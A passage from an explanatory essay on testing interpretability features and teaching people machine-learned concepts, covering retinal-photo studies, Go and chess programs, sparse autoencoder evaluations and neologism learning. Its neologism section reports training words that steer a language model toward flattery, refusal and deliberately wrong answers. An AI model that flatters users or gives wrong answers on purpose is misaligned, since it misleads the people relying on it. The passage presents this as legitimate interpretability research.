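Then 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of such photographs took a test. In each of 100 trials they saw a male and a female eye side by side and picked the male one, without finding out whether they were right. A lesson of about 15 minutes followed, which described and illustrated the differences and gave 50 practice trials with feedback. They then took another 100-trial test. The ophthalmologists' accuracy rose from 51.6 to 65.9 percent and the others' from 52.0 to 66.2 percent.

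The study had no control group that skipped the lesson, but this matters less than it does in chess, because guessing gives 50 percent and nobody would learn which eye is male from being more alert or from doing a hundred trials without feedback. It is harder to say which part of the lesson worked, because participants could have used the feedback to learn differences that nobody had described to them.

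The measurements give some reason to suspect that it did. In the 400 photographs, the five differences between the sexes ranged from 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. An ideal observer using only the largest difference would pick the male eye about 58 percent of the time, assuming the measurements follow a normal distribution. Combining all five would give about 65 percent if they were independent, but they can't be, because a network of vessels with more branches also has more branching points. Participants who relied on these differences alone should therefore have scored below 65 percent, yet both groups scored about 66. Perhaps they learned to see other differences during practice. The test photographs may also have been easier, as the differences were considerably larger in the earlier set of 100.

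Delavari and colleagues note that people ended up about as accurate as the network, which they consider consistent with people having adopted all the knowledge obtained from it. But two observers can be equally accurate while relying on different cues. The researchers confirmed that the five differences exist in human eyes. They did not check whether the network uses them, and a learning test can't show that, because people can learn and benefit from a cue that the network doesn't rely on.

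Unlike AlphaZero's concepts, the retinal cues could also be described in words people already had, such as a "darker area around the optic disc". This may be why years of experience gave the ophthalmologists no advantage over beginners, whereas the queen sacrifice probably makes sense only to a strong player. The best choice of learner can therefore depend on the concept being taught.

### What Go players learned from their programs

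Go provides evidence from far more people, over years instead of hours, although nobody set out to teach them a particular feature. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and a free program based on the same technology appeared in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* reviews work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of Go players' decisions had been fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

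Shin and colleagues (2023) linked the improvement to new ideas, finding that novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that they found a marked increase in opening innovation and better moves in human games between 2018 and 2021. In a separate study, Shin and colleagues used a natural experiment. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, unlike players with access. This comes closest to the control group missing from the grandmaster study, although military service may also leave less time for practice.

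Players can benefit from a program by copying it, without understanding why its moves work. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes an analysis of 300 years of human games, in which players' moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, with a steep increase from 2017. The paper suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Opening moves are easy to memorise, so a match in the opening is weak evidence that a player has learned a new concept. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, one of AlphaGo's creators, recalls that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the traditional corner sequences and then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play. This is also weak evidence, because players can memorise those sequences too.

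A change in how players handle the whole board would be harder to explain by memory. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures one whole-board property, called tension. For each position, the Go program KataGo estimates which player will end up owning each point. The researchers add a stone at a random empty point, see how the estimates change, and repeat this many times. Groups of stones and disputed areas get a strong link if their estimates change together, though the link's strength also depends on how close they are to each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of link strengths, which is high when many parts of the board depend on one another.

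In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension stayed roughly level until 2007, rose from 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then remained high. Since 2016, professionals have played with almost as much tension as a strong neural program. Cerioli and colleagues argue that the rise isn't just a result of people getting better at Go, because higher-ranked human players generally play with less tension than lower-ranked ones. Beginners create tension by fighting over every group at close quarters.

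It is doubtful how much of the change came from AlphaGo, because tension began rising in 2008, eight years before a program beat a top professional. Cerioli and colleagues connect the rise with earlier programs such as Crazy Stone, but the best players had much less to learn from those. A new generation of players or new ways of training could also have raised tension. The reported significance (p = 0.002) is for a straight-line fit to the whole period, which doesn't test for a jump in 2016. The comparison across ranks includes beginners, and the differences between beginners and experts may not match those between generations of professionals.

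Together with the army comparison, these studies make it likely that people learned from superhuman programs without anyone identifying a feature inside a network. A professional asked in 2015 to judge features from such a network might have rejected some that a professional today would recognise. But no one connected the changes in human play with particular features, so the Go studies can't show which features deserved a better rating.

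### Why failure is weaker evidence than success

Success in a well-controlled learning test shows that the examples share something people can learn and use, but not that people have learned the model's exact concept. A grandmaster might learn a simpler rule from the bishop detour, such as "look for a way to weaken the king's pawns before developing", which gives the right move in half the puzzles. Even so, examples of a meaningless feature would have no shared rule for people to learn, apart from general lessons that the control group would also learn.

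Failure has many more possible causes, whether the learner is a person or a student network. The feature may be meaningless, but the lesson may also have been too short or the learner too weak. The ophthalmologists performed at chance even though they usually know whether a patient is a man or a woman, and so must have seen a great many photographs with the answer attached. That failure was misleading, because a short lesson on where to look raised them above chance, although they had had no reason to study the difference before. Delavari and colleagues cite a similar case. People thought that sorting day-old chicks by sex took long experience, but once researchers had found a simple distinguishing feature and explained it, novices did as well as professionals.

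Success on a teaching test can be much stronger evidence than failure. Suppose a large, controlled test succeeds for 40 percent of good features and 5 percent of meaningless ones, and that a feature is equally likely to be good or meaningless before the test. Success raises the probability that the feature is good from 50 to 89 percent. Failure lowers it only to 39 percent, because most good features fail too.

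A small test loses this advantage. Assume that a lesson raises the chance of solving a puzzle from 25 to 50 percent if the concept is good and has no effect if it is meaningless. With four puzzles before the lesson and four after, scores will improve 66 percent of the time for a good concept and 34 percent of the time for a meaningless one. If the concept was initially 50 percent likely to be good, a gain raises that probability to only 66 percent, and no gain lowers it to 34 percent. For a single concept in the grandmaster study, success was therefore not much more informative than failure.

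A grandmaster's failure to learn a concept is a poor reason to call it meaningless, because all the concepts the grandmasters studied had already improved the play of a student network. The network also went through its examples many times, while the grandmasters had four solved puzzles per concept and a fixed amount of time. Schut and colleagues suggest giving players more time and letting them try their own moves against AlphaZero to see how it replies. If scores rise with longer lessons, the teaching was at fault. If several experts don't improve however long they study, while student networks keep learning from the same positions, it becomes more plausible that people can't learn the concept, at least from examples alone.

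## Tests that do not need anyone to understand the feature

If no one can learn a concept, evidence that it is real has to come from tests that don't require understanding it. Researchers can change a feature and see what the network does, compare features with known facts about the input, retrain the autoencoder, or check a prediction against the world. Someone still has to decide what counts as a right answer, and that decision often relies on human concepts.

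### Amplifying a concept in AlphaZero

A concept vector can separate positions accurately even if the network never uses it. Schut and colleagues therefore pushed AlphaZero's activations towards a concept's vector and checked whether its moves changed to match. With **z** for a layer's activations and **v** for the vector, the amplified activations are:

**z̃** = (1 − α)**z** + αβ(‖**z**‖/‖**v**‖)**v**

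The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original activations to replace. The ratio of lengths scales the vector to the length of the activations, and β adjusts its strength. Suppose **z** is (3, 4), which has length 5, **v** is (0, 2), α is 0.1 and β is 1. The result is 0.9 × (3, 4) + 0.1 × 2.5 × (0, 2) = (2.7, 4.1). The concept's neuron rises from 4 to 4.1, and the other falls from 3 to 2.7.

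The best value of β overall was 0.01, which would leave the example at (2.7, 3.605), little more than a 10 percent cut. The same setting has a larger effect in a layer with 16,384 activations. If they were all equally large, each would be 1/128 of the total length. A vector that uses only one activation would then add 1.28α times that activation's size, which is more than the α times its size that the activation loses.

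The researchers tested amplification on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess puzzles grouped by theme, with 100 positions per theme and a list of correct moves for each position. They counted the puzzles that AlphaZero's policy solved with and without amplification and reported the relative change, so going from 50 to 55 solved puzzles would be a 10 percent gain. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve AlphaZero's results on that theme's puzzles. The gains were largest for the vectors that had best separated held-out positions with the theme from those without it.

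This is good evidence that AlphaZero's policy responds to these directions in roughly the way their labels suggest. It also supports using accuracy on held-out positions to choose between vectors. But the better vectors belonged to a different selection of themes, so their puzzles may have been easier to improve on. Because the formula shrinks everything else in the layer, a useful control would be to shrink the activations without adding a vector.

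People had labelled all these themes and supplied the solutions. A newly discovered concept has no list of solutions, but researchers could use the final AlphaZero's moves instead. They could amplify the concept's vector in an earlier checkpoint and see whether that checkpoint agrees with the final version more often, especially on the concept's prototypes. If it did, that would show that the network can act on the vector. To find out whether it normally does so, they would have to remove the vector and see whether the network plays worse.

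### Steering a language model

Steering is the same kind of intervention in a language model. In their comparison of 90 autoencoders, Wang and colleagues added a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generated text. A second language model then gave the text three ratings from 0 to 2, for presence of the feature's concept, instruction following and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, and is zero if any rating is zero. For example, ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

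Average scores for the three language models were between 0.13 and 0.17 out of a possible 2. Choosing better features raised them to between 0.29 and 0.40. The researchers chose features by amplifying each one and measuring the change in the average of −log *p* over the *k* most probable next tokens. They treat a lower value as greater confidence, but the value can also rise when the model becomes more confident. For example, if the two most probable tokens go from 50 and 30 percent to 80 and 10 percent, it rises from 0.95 to 1.26. This doesn't affect the selection, which uses only the size of the change.

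The link between interpretability and steering was weak overall but varied considerably with the number of active features per token. The Kendall coefficient was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520. Each group had only 15 autoencoders, so the negative figure is compatible with no relation.

The near-zero coefficient after feature selection relates interpretability to the percentage improvement from selection, not to the resulting steering score. Suppose selection raises one autoencoder's score from 0.2 to 0.4 and another's from 0.1 to 0.2. Both improve by 100 percent, but the first still scores twice as high. More interpretable autoencoders could therefore remain better for steering even though selection doesn't improve their scores by a larger percentage.

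The larger problem for an unfamiliar feature is that the steering score depends on a description. The judge has to know which concept to look for in the text, so a feature that no one can describe can't get a meaningful score. The selection step doesn't need a description, but it only detects that a feature has a strong effect, and a direction that merely disrupts the model could have one too.

### Using the board as an answer key

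A program can work out many facts about a board game position exactly. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* to score autoencoders without raters. They studied two small language models trained to predict the next move from lists of moves, without ever seeing a board. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million chess games between people. The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each model.

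They then wrote programs that check whether a position has a given property. "There is a white knight on f3" is one of 768 such properties in chess, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. Others are strategic, such as whether a piece is pinned, meaning that moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it. The autoencoders get two scores:

- **Coverage.** For each property, find the feature that matches it best, as measured by F1. Coverage is the average of these best scores.
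- **Board reconstruction.** In 1,000 games, find every feature that is right at least 95 percent of the time as a sign of some property. Use those features to rebuild the boards in another 1,000 games, and compute F1 for the result.

The table shows the best scores for pieces on squares. The linear probes were trained on the correct answers, so their scores indicate how much information the activations contain.

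| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike automated interpretability scores, these scores clearly separate trained networks from random ones. They also showed that autoencoders with 8,192 features were better than those with 4,096, a difference that did not appear in the usual measures of sparsity and prediction loss.

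Coverage is much lower than reconstruction, probably because many features respond to a piece only in certain configurations. Several narrow features together can match a property that each alone matches poorly, as with the striped bellies in the bird photographs. A rater who saw only one of the features for a knight on f3 might wonder why it does not respond to most positions with a knight on that square.

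High scores show that an autoencoder has recovered facts the network represents, but only facts on the researchers' list. Karvonen and colleagues chose the strategic properties from their own knowledge of chess and from earlier work on AlphaZero, and they acknowledge that the list may leave out important concepts. A feature for an unlisted concept may even lower coverage if the autoencoder could have used that feature for a listed property instead. These two networks are also unlikely to contain superhuman concepts, since one learned from random moves and the other from human games.

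Later work has the same limitation. *Playing Dumb* (2026) trained autoencoders on Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different strengths, and checked them against 93 labelled concepts: 64 concern the location of pieces, and 29 are properties such as checks and open files. Each autoencoder has 16,384 features, but only the best match for each concept counts, so at most 93 features, or 0.6 percent, can contribute to the result.

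In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied the rules for changing the board rather than the state of the board. In Othello, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs. The researchers inserted illegal moves into games and measured how far the network's activations shifted from each move to the next. Their detector gives a move a high score if the shifts from that move on are unusually small compared with those before it.

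The detector scored a randomly chosen illegal move higher than a randomly chosen legal one about 68 percent of the time using the raw activations, and about 75 percent using features from the best of eight autoencoder designs. Guessing would give 50 percent. The detector needs neither labels nor an interpretation of any feature, but because it combines all the features, its success doesn't show that any single one is meaningful. The correct answers also depend on rules that people wrote, although the rules of Othello are complete, which no list of strategic concepts can be.

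Reading a board from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network treats the board consistently. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and colleagues on an Othello network trained on championship games. The network would predict a move after one sequence of moves but not after another that led to the same board.

### Artificial activations with known features

Researchers can avoid human concepts by inventing the features. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from known random directions and tested whether autoencoders could recover them. Most of the autoencoders recovered few of the directions, but one design recovered nearly all of them in an easier version where all directions were equally common.

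*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses data that is larger and more like a language model's activations. In this data, some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one is present. One autoencoder design reconstructed the activations more accurately by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features, so a researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have preferred it.

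Artificial data can also show whether other measures can be trusted. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an artificial dataset with 16,384 known directions and two measures of how well an autoencoder recovers them. One pairs each learned direction with a true one and averages the cosine similarities. The other compares when the learned and true features are active. Researchers can train many autoencoders on this data and check whether a score that is easier to obtain rises as recovery improves.

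The artificial directions have no meaning, so familiar concepts have no advantage over unfamiliar ones. But researchers can't use them to validate human ratings, because there is no text or chess position behind the activations for a rater to look at. Recovering artificial features is also weak evidence about a real network unless that network's activations are sums of a few directions, as the superposition hypothesis assumes.

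### Features that return when training starts again

Researchers test a feature by training a second autoencoder on the same data, with different random starting weights, and looking for the same feature. If it appears with only one set of starting weights, it is more likely to be an accident of training than a unit of the network.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize their average similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, and smaller ones trained on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent. Even when nine autoencoders were compared,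 about 35 percent of the features in each appeared in none of the others.

Features that recurred in more autoencoders had higher automated interpretability scores on average. But one feature that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.865, even though its similarity to its partner in the other autoencoder was only 0.10. A rater could not have known that the feature might be missing after a second training run.

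In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared about 75 percent of the time, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The average is much higher than for Llama, but GPT-2 is a smaller model and its autoencoders were smaller, and smaller autoencoders tend to share more features. This study also required only the decoder directions to match.

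The researchers called a feature stable if it returned in at least 95 percent of runs and unstable if it returned in at most 5 percent. Removing stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, but four unstable features still accounted for more activity than one stable feature. Unstable features were also more likely to respond to fragments of words, which automated descriptions mentioned for 39 percent of unstable features and 11 percent of stable ones.

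Recurrence across runs is useful evidence for a feature, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to understand the feature. Failure to recur is harder to interpret, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from different runs lie in largely the same region of activation space. The region may be real even if the autoencoder divides it differently each time.

An example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A second run finds (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. No direction from the first run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any from the second, so at a threshold of 0.7 no feature counts as recurring, even though both sets span the same space.

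If a chess concept needed several dimensions, a rater might see a different set of fragments in each run. None would look convincing or reappear in the next run, so the concept would fail both tests. Researchers would then have to test the whole region, for instance by removing it from the network. Recurrence also does not guarantee that a direction means anything. The direction that puzzled Neel Nanda reappeared in runs from different starting points, but there was evidence that it might be an artefact.

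### Features that respond to new examples

The examples on a rater's display are ones where the feature is active, so they can't reveal the cases it misses. A feature might respond to twenty requests for harmful information and ignore a hundred others. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a feature responds to new text that resembles its examples:

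1. Collect 15 short texts that activate the feature, including the ten that activate it most.
2. Show them to a language model, without a description of the feature, and have it write ten similar texts.
3. Run the new texts through the original model. The feature's sensitivity is the share that activate it.

They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,000 features they sampled, 2,061 were common enough to test and still responded to shortened versions of their example texts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. A rater would understand what these features respond to but would overestimate how often they respond to it.

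The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared some of them with the originals without knowing each text's source. They judged 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from that feature's examples, versus 83 percent of texts that did activate it. This supports the method for familiar concepts, but the check included only features with high interpretability scores.

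Larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can take over cases from a general one. A feature for mathematics, for example, may not activate on algebra because another feature covers it. The general feature's examples would still look clear to a rater.

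Features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores are especially relevant to unfamiliar concepts, because a language model can continue their pattern even though the usual score suggests that they have none. Tian and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to noise in the automated score, because these features looked interpretable when they inspected them. If so, few of them represent concepts that people lack. But the ones that stayed puzzling after inspection would be worth testing further, since a language model can reproduce a pattern without anyone recognising it.

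Low sensitivity is more ambiguous, because the language model has to identify the pattern before it can imitate it, even though the method doesn't require a description. Given the examples for feature 1544, a language model that identified only the letters and digits might write random base64 instead of encoded text. The feature would correctly stay inactive, but it would get a low score because of the language model's mistake.

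### Explanations that survive a near miss

A chess explanation can be tested on new positions instead of new text. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test whether the ideas in an explanation hold in positions where a player has kept an advantage and fail in positions where the advantage is gone. They call each idea a motif and write it as a short program that returns true or false for any position.

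The researchers build a test from a chess position in which the best move keeps a modest advantage and another move loses it. The engine Stockfish plays on from both moves. Positions that follow the best move and keep the advantage are positives, and those that follow the weaker move are negatives. The researchers also create near misses, which start with the best move but lose the advantage through a weaker move later. A language model proposes motifs from four positives and four negatives. The researchers then test each motif on eight new positives, eight new negatives and eight near misses. The motif's score is the lowest of its accuracies on the three groups.

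In one example, the best move is the pawn capture cxd4 and the weaker one is the queen capture Qxb5. The proposed motif, "Black has a pawn on d6", is true of the positives and false of the negatives, but it is also true of a near miss, where the advantage has gone. If this happened in all eight near misses, the motif would be right on all eight positives and all eight negatives but none of the near misses, and would score zero. Another motif, which requires an advanced white pawn and no black bishop or knight in White's half of the board, scored 87.5 percent, so it was right on at least seven of the eight positions in every group.

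When the researchers simply asked Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, for motifs, its average score was 3.1 percent. Their method, BinProp, raised this to 29.6 percent. The model first proposes motifs over 100 rounds. BinProp keeps those that hold more often in 100,000 good positions than in 100,000 bad ones and don't overlap too much with motifs already kept. Being ahead in material, for example, holds in 61.5 percent of the good positions and 5.5 percent of the bad ones. To explain a particular move, BinProp then chooses the motifs from this collection that best fit the eight positions shown.

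All eight language models improved in chess, though one gain was small enough to be due to chance. The method doesn't always help in other games. In draughts, Fable 5's score fell from 35.5 to 24.1 percent.

A score of 29.6 percent is also below what chance could produce. A motif whose true-or-false result was random at each position would average about 35 percent, because it would usually be right on at least two or three positions in every group. Real motifs can do worse because positions within a group resemble one another, so a motif that fails on one near miss often fails on most of them. A motif with a single random result for each whole group would average only 12.5 percent. BinProp is therefore a clear improvement on simply asking, but most of its motifs still fail badly on at least one group.

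There is some evidence that the score measures useful chess knowledge. Press and Golubev built simple position evaluators from sets of ten motifs. The evaluators with higher-scoring motifs agreed more often with Stockfish about which of two continuations was better (a correlation of 0.66).

They also asked fifteen titled players to choose between two explanations without seeing the scores. Two players who judged the same question chose the same explanation 63 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Overall, the players only slightly preferred the explanation with the higher score:

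| Questions | Answers | Preferred the higher-scoring explanation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 232 | 60.8% | 49.8–71.5% |
| At least 75 percent agreement | 133 | 68.4% | 51.4–84.0% |
| Unanimous | 71 | 77.5% | 52.9–95.2% |

The intervals are wide, and the one for all questions just includes 50 percent. Selection alone could produce the rise towards the bottom of the table, so the rise doesn't establish that the score works best when the right choice is clear. If every player had a 60.8 percent chance of preferring the higher-scoring explanation on every question, they would prefer it on 71 percent of the questions where two players agree and 79 percent of those where three agree. The unanimous questions therefore add little to the overall result.

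These tests all evaluate explanations of a position, not features inside an engine. Press and Golubev say they do not measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning, and BinProp does not use a network's activations. A motif could correctly explain why a move is good even if Stockfish chose it for another reason.

Researchers could still use the same positions to test a feature, replacing the program with the condition "the feature is active". A feature that was active in the positives and inactive in both the negatives and the near misses would track something connected with the advantage, even if nobody could describe it. Failure would be weaker evidence, because a real feature may represent something that has little to do with who is better.

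BinProp's motifs show that a rule can be precise and testable even if people don't use it. One motif counts material only in the rectangle between the squares c3 and f6 and requires a lead of two points there. Few players would think of a position this way, but anyone can run the program and check how often it is right.

### Checking a feature against biology

The correct answers in chess usually come from another engine, but in biology they can come from nature. *InterPLM* (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences instead of text. Some features matched annotations in protein databases, which record, for example, where a protein binds to other molecules. Others seemed coherent but matched no existing annotation. The paper used a language model to suggest what these features represent, and used features to fill in annotations missing from the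 databases.

What this proves depends on how someone checks the prediction. Suppose a feature is active on part of a protein where the database lists no binding site. If another database or an older paper already records one there, the match is useful evidence that the feature isn't noise, but somebody already had the concept. If no record exists, a biologist would have to alter that part of the protein and measure whether the protein still binds. The researchers describe some of their unfamiliar patterns as "potentially new protein motifs", and confirming them would require an experiment of this kind.

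New observations are a middle option between existing records and laboratory experiments. In the retinal study, measurements of new photographs confirmed several of the differences between male and female eyes that a network had suggested. This confirmation didn't require trusting the network, but measuring photographs can't show what causes the differences.

A feature could correctly predict a protein's missing annotation by recognising its family, without representing anything about binding, because proteins that descend from a common ancestor often share both their sequence and their function. Biologists could guard against this by comparing members of the same family. Suppose they alter the same region in 20 proteins where the feature is active and 20 relatives where it is not, all of which bind to the same molecule. If binding stops in 15 of the first group and 2 of the second, the feature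 tracks a difference that affects binding, even if nobody can yet say what the difference is. Researchers could separately test whether ESM-2 itself relies on the feature by removing it and seeing which predictions change.

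## New words and model explanations for unfamiliar concepts

A biologist could confirm that a protein feature tracks something real and still have no word for it. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, in such cases. They treat interpretability as communication between humans and machines that have different concepts. Without a name for a machine's concept, people can't easily discuss it, ask about it or tell the machine to use it.

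The words that survive in a language tend to be neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is too broad to convey much. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want names for machine concepts to have a similar level of detail, between an account of every weight and a record of inputs and outputs. They also think new names would reduce confirmation bias. Researchers once gave the name "sentiment neuron" to a neuron that roughly tracks whether a text is positive or negative. An unfamiliar name would have reminded readers that the neuron probably differs from the human idea of sentiment. Similarly, a rater who labels feature 1544 "base64" has little reason to investigate it further.

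### Whether a long description would do

One objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept by combining words they already have. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a description in ordinary language may exist for any concept, but reply that it could be long and cumbersome. Someone without the word "house" would have to describe a house every time, and could not form "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are useful, but the title of their paper, "We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary", makes the stronger claim that they are necessary.

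A new word helps people understand a concept only if something else supplies the word's meaning. The word "fork" saves chess players time, but a beginner learns what it means from a description or examples. The imagined feature that depends on 190 pairs of facts about a position also has a complete description, but it is too long to use during a game. A name would let players refer to the feature without making them any better at recognising it.

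### Training one new word

In neologism learning, the meaning comes from examples. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, the token's embedding. Researchers add one token, train only its embedding, and freeze the rest of the model, which therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, did this with Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google. Suppose the new word is "blick" and the concept is answering in a single sentence:

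1. Take 700 questions and have a stronger model write three single-sentence answers to each.
2. Add "Give me a blick answer" to every question. The embedding of "blick" starts as a copy of an ordinary word's embedding, in this case that of "accurate".
3. Adjust the embedding until Gemma tends to give single-sentence answers instead of its usual ones.
4. Ask Gemma what "blick" means.

The training loss in step 3 rewards the embedding for making the wanted answer more probable, both relative to the usual answer and compared with before training. The first comparison alone would not be enough, because it also improves when both answers become less probable and the usual one falls faster.

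Gemma's usual answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training answers averaged 1.2. On 100 new questions, the trained word closed 98 percent of that gap, which corresponds to about two sentences per answer. The table gives the percentage of the gap closed for each of the seven concepts, first by the word itself and then by Gemma's attempted explanations of it.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
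|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

The new words also worked for more specific concepts, such as vocabulary connected with islands. The researchers took five such concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and the new words scored between 1.54 and 1.91 out of 2. The training answers, whose prompts stated the concept, scored between 1.72 and 1.92. Gemma's answers to prompts that didn't mention it scored at most 0.4.

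People already understood all of these concepts. An earlier experiment by Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to capture one of the model's own concepts, its idea of a good answer. Gemma rated several of its answers to each question, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. Gemma gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not" good. So the word has roughly the intended effect, even with "not", which was absent from its training. But a person who wants to know what Gemma considers good still has to read the answers and guess. Comparing the new word with the ordinary word "good" would show whether the two differ in meaning.

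Hewitt and colleagues also tested a concept further from everyday language. They called an answer "likely" if Gemini, a stronger model, gave it a clearly higher average probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced likely answers 67 percent of the time with a trained word, and 28 percent of the time with five examples in the prompt instead. Brevity explains some of this, since 63 percent of the answers to the trained word were also short. But when the researchers asked for answers with many numbers, 10 percent were likely and 5 percent were short. When they asked for numbers and likely answers together, 24 percent were likely and only 4 percent were short. The word therefore captured something besides length. Gemma's description of it would be a harder test than the seven in the table, because nobody has a ready description to compare it with.

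### The word "lack"

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* describes an informal early experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word it had learned for single-sentence answers. One was "lack", which they first took for a failure. But when they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than the names of three ingredients and the word "Repeat". The word also shortened answers from another model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that strikes people as unrelated to the original but has a similar effect on the model.

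On the scale used in the table, "lack" closed about 65 percent of the gap. Spelling is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers know of no synonym for brevity that shares a word fragment with "lack". Another of Gemma's suggestions, "record", had no effect, so not every odd request shortens the answers. But "text" closed 60 percent, and it has no obvious connection with brevity either. Finding out how unusual "lack" is would require trying a few hundred ordinary words in the same sentence. The "machine-only" label also depends on the researchers' own sense of the word, and people who had to write "a lack answer" might well leave things out.

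Some of the other synonyms may come from the embedding's starting point. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and Gemma offered "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5 percent of the gap. In such cases Gemma may be describing what remains of the old word instead of what training added. Training the same concept from several starting words would show which synonyms persist.

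### Putting the description in place of the word

Because a model's description of a new word can be wrong, Hewitt and colleagues test it with a method they call plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the description and measure whether the answers change in the same way. The results can differ from a human rater's judgment in either direction. Most people would accept "detailed" as a synonym for a word that produces long answers, yet asking for a detailed answer made the answers slightly shorter. Most would reject "lack" as a synonym, even though it works when substituted.

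For longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about the word, such as what kind of responses it refers to. Gemini then condensed the replies into one instruction. These instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, compared with 92 percent for the trained words. But the instructions may reflect the style of Gemma's replies as much as their content, because the new word was in the question and affects the reply. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for "like". A useful control would be to give Gemini ordinary answers produced with the word, without any questions about its meaning, and see whether its instruction works as well.

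A description can also pass the substitution test and misstate the concept. The instruction for wrong answers is to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to be "completely unhelpful and brief". Its score of 127 percent corresponds to a wrongness rating of about 9.3 out of 10, while the training answers averaged 7.6 and the trained word about 7.8. Someone who read this instruction would expect gibberish and be unprepared for a fluent, plausible falsehood. The test missed this difference because it measured only wrongness, and gibberish is also wrong. To detect the difference, a judge could try to tell answers produced by the description from answers produced by the word, or researchers could compute how probable the original training answers are under each. If those answers are much less probable under the description than under the word, the description is of something else.

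Applying the method to the chess player's twenty positions requires a model that handles both positions and language, which rules out AlphaZero because it has no vocabulary to extend. A language model that had learned to play chess could in principle learn a word from the positions, but it might not be able to say what the word means. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* acknowledges that nobody knows under what conditions such self-descriptions work, and suggests they may be less likely to work when a concept has less to do with particular words.

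### Learning from the model in conversation

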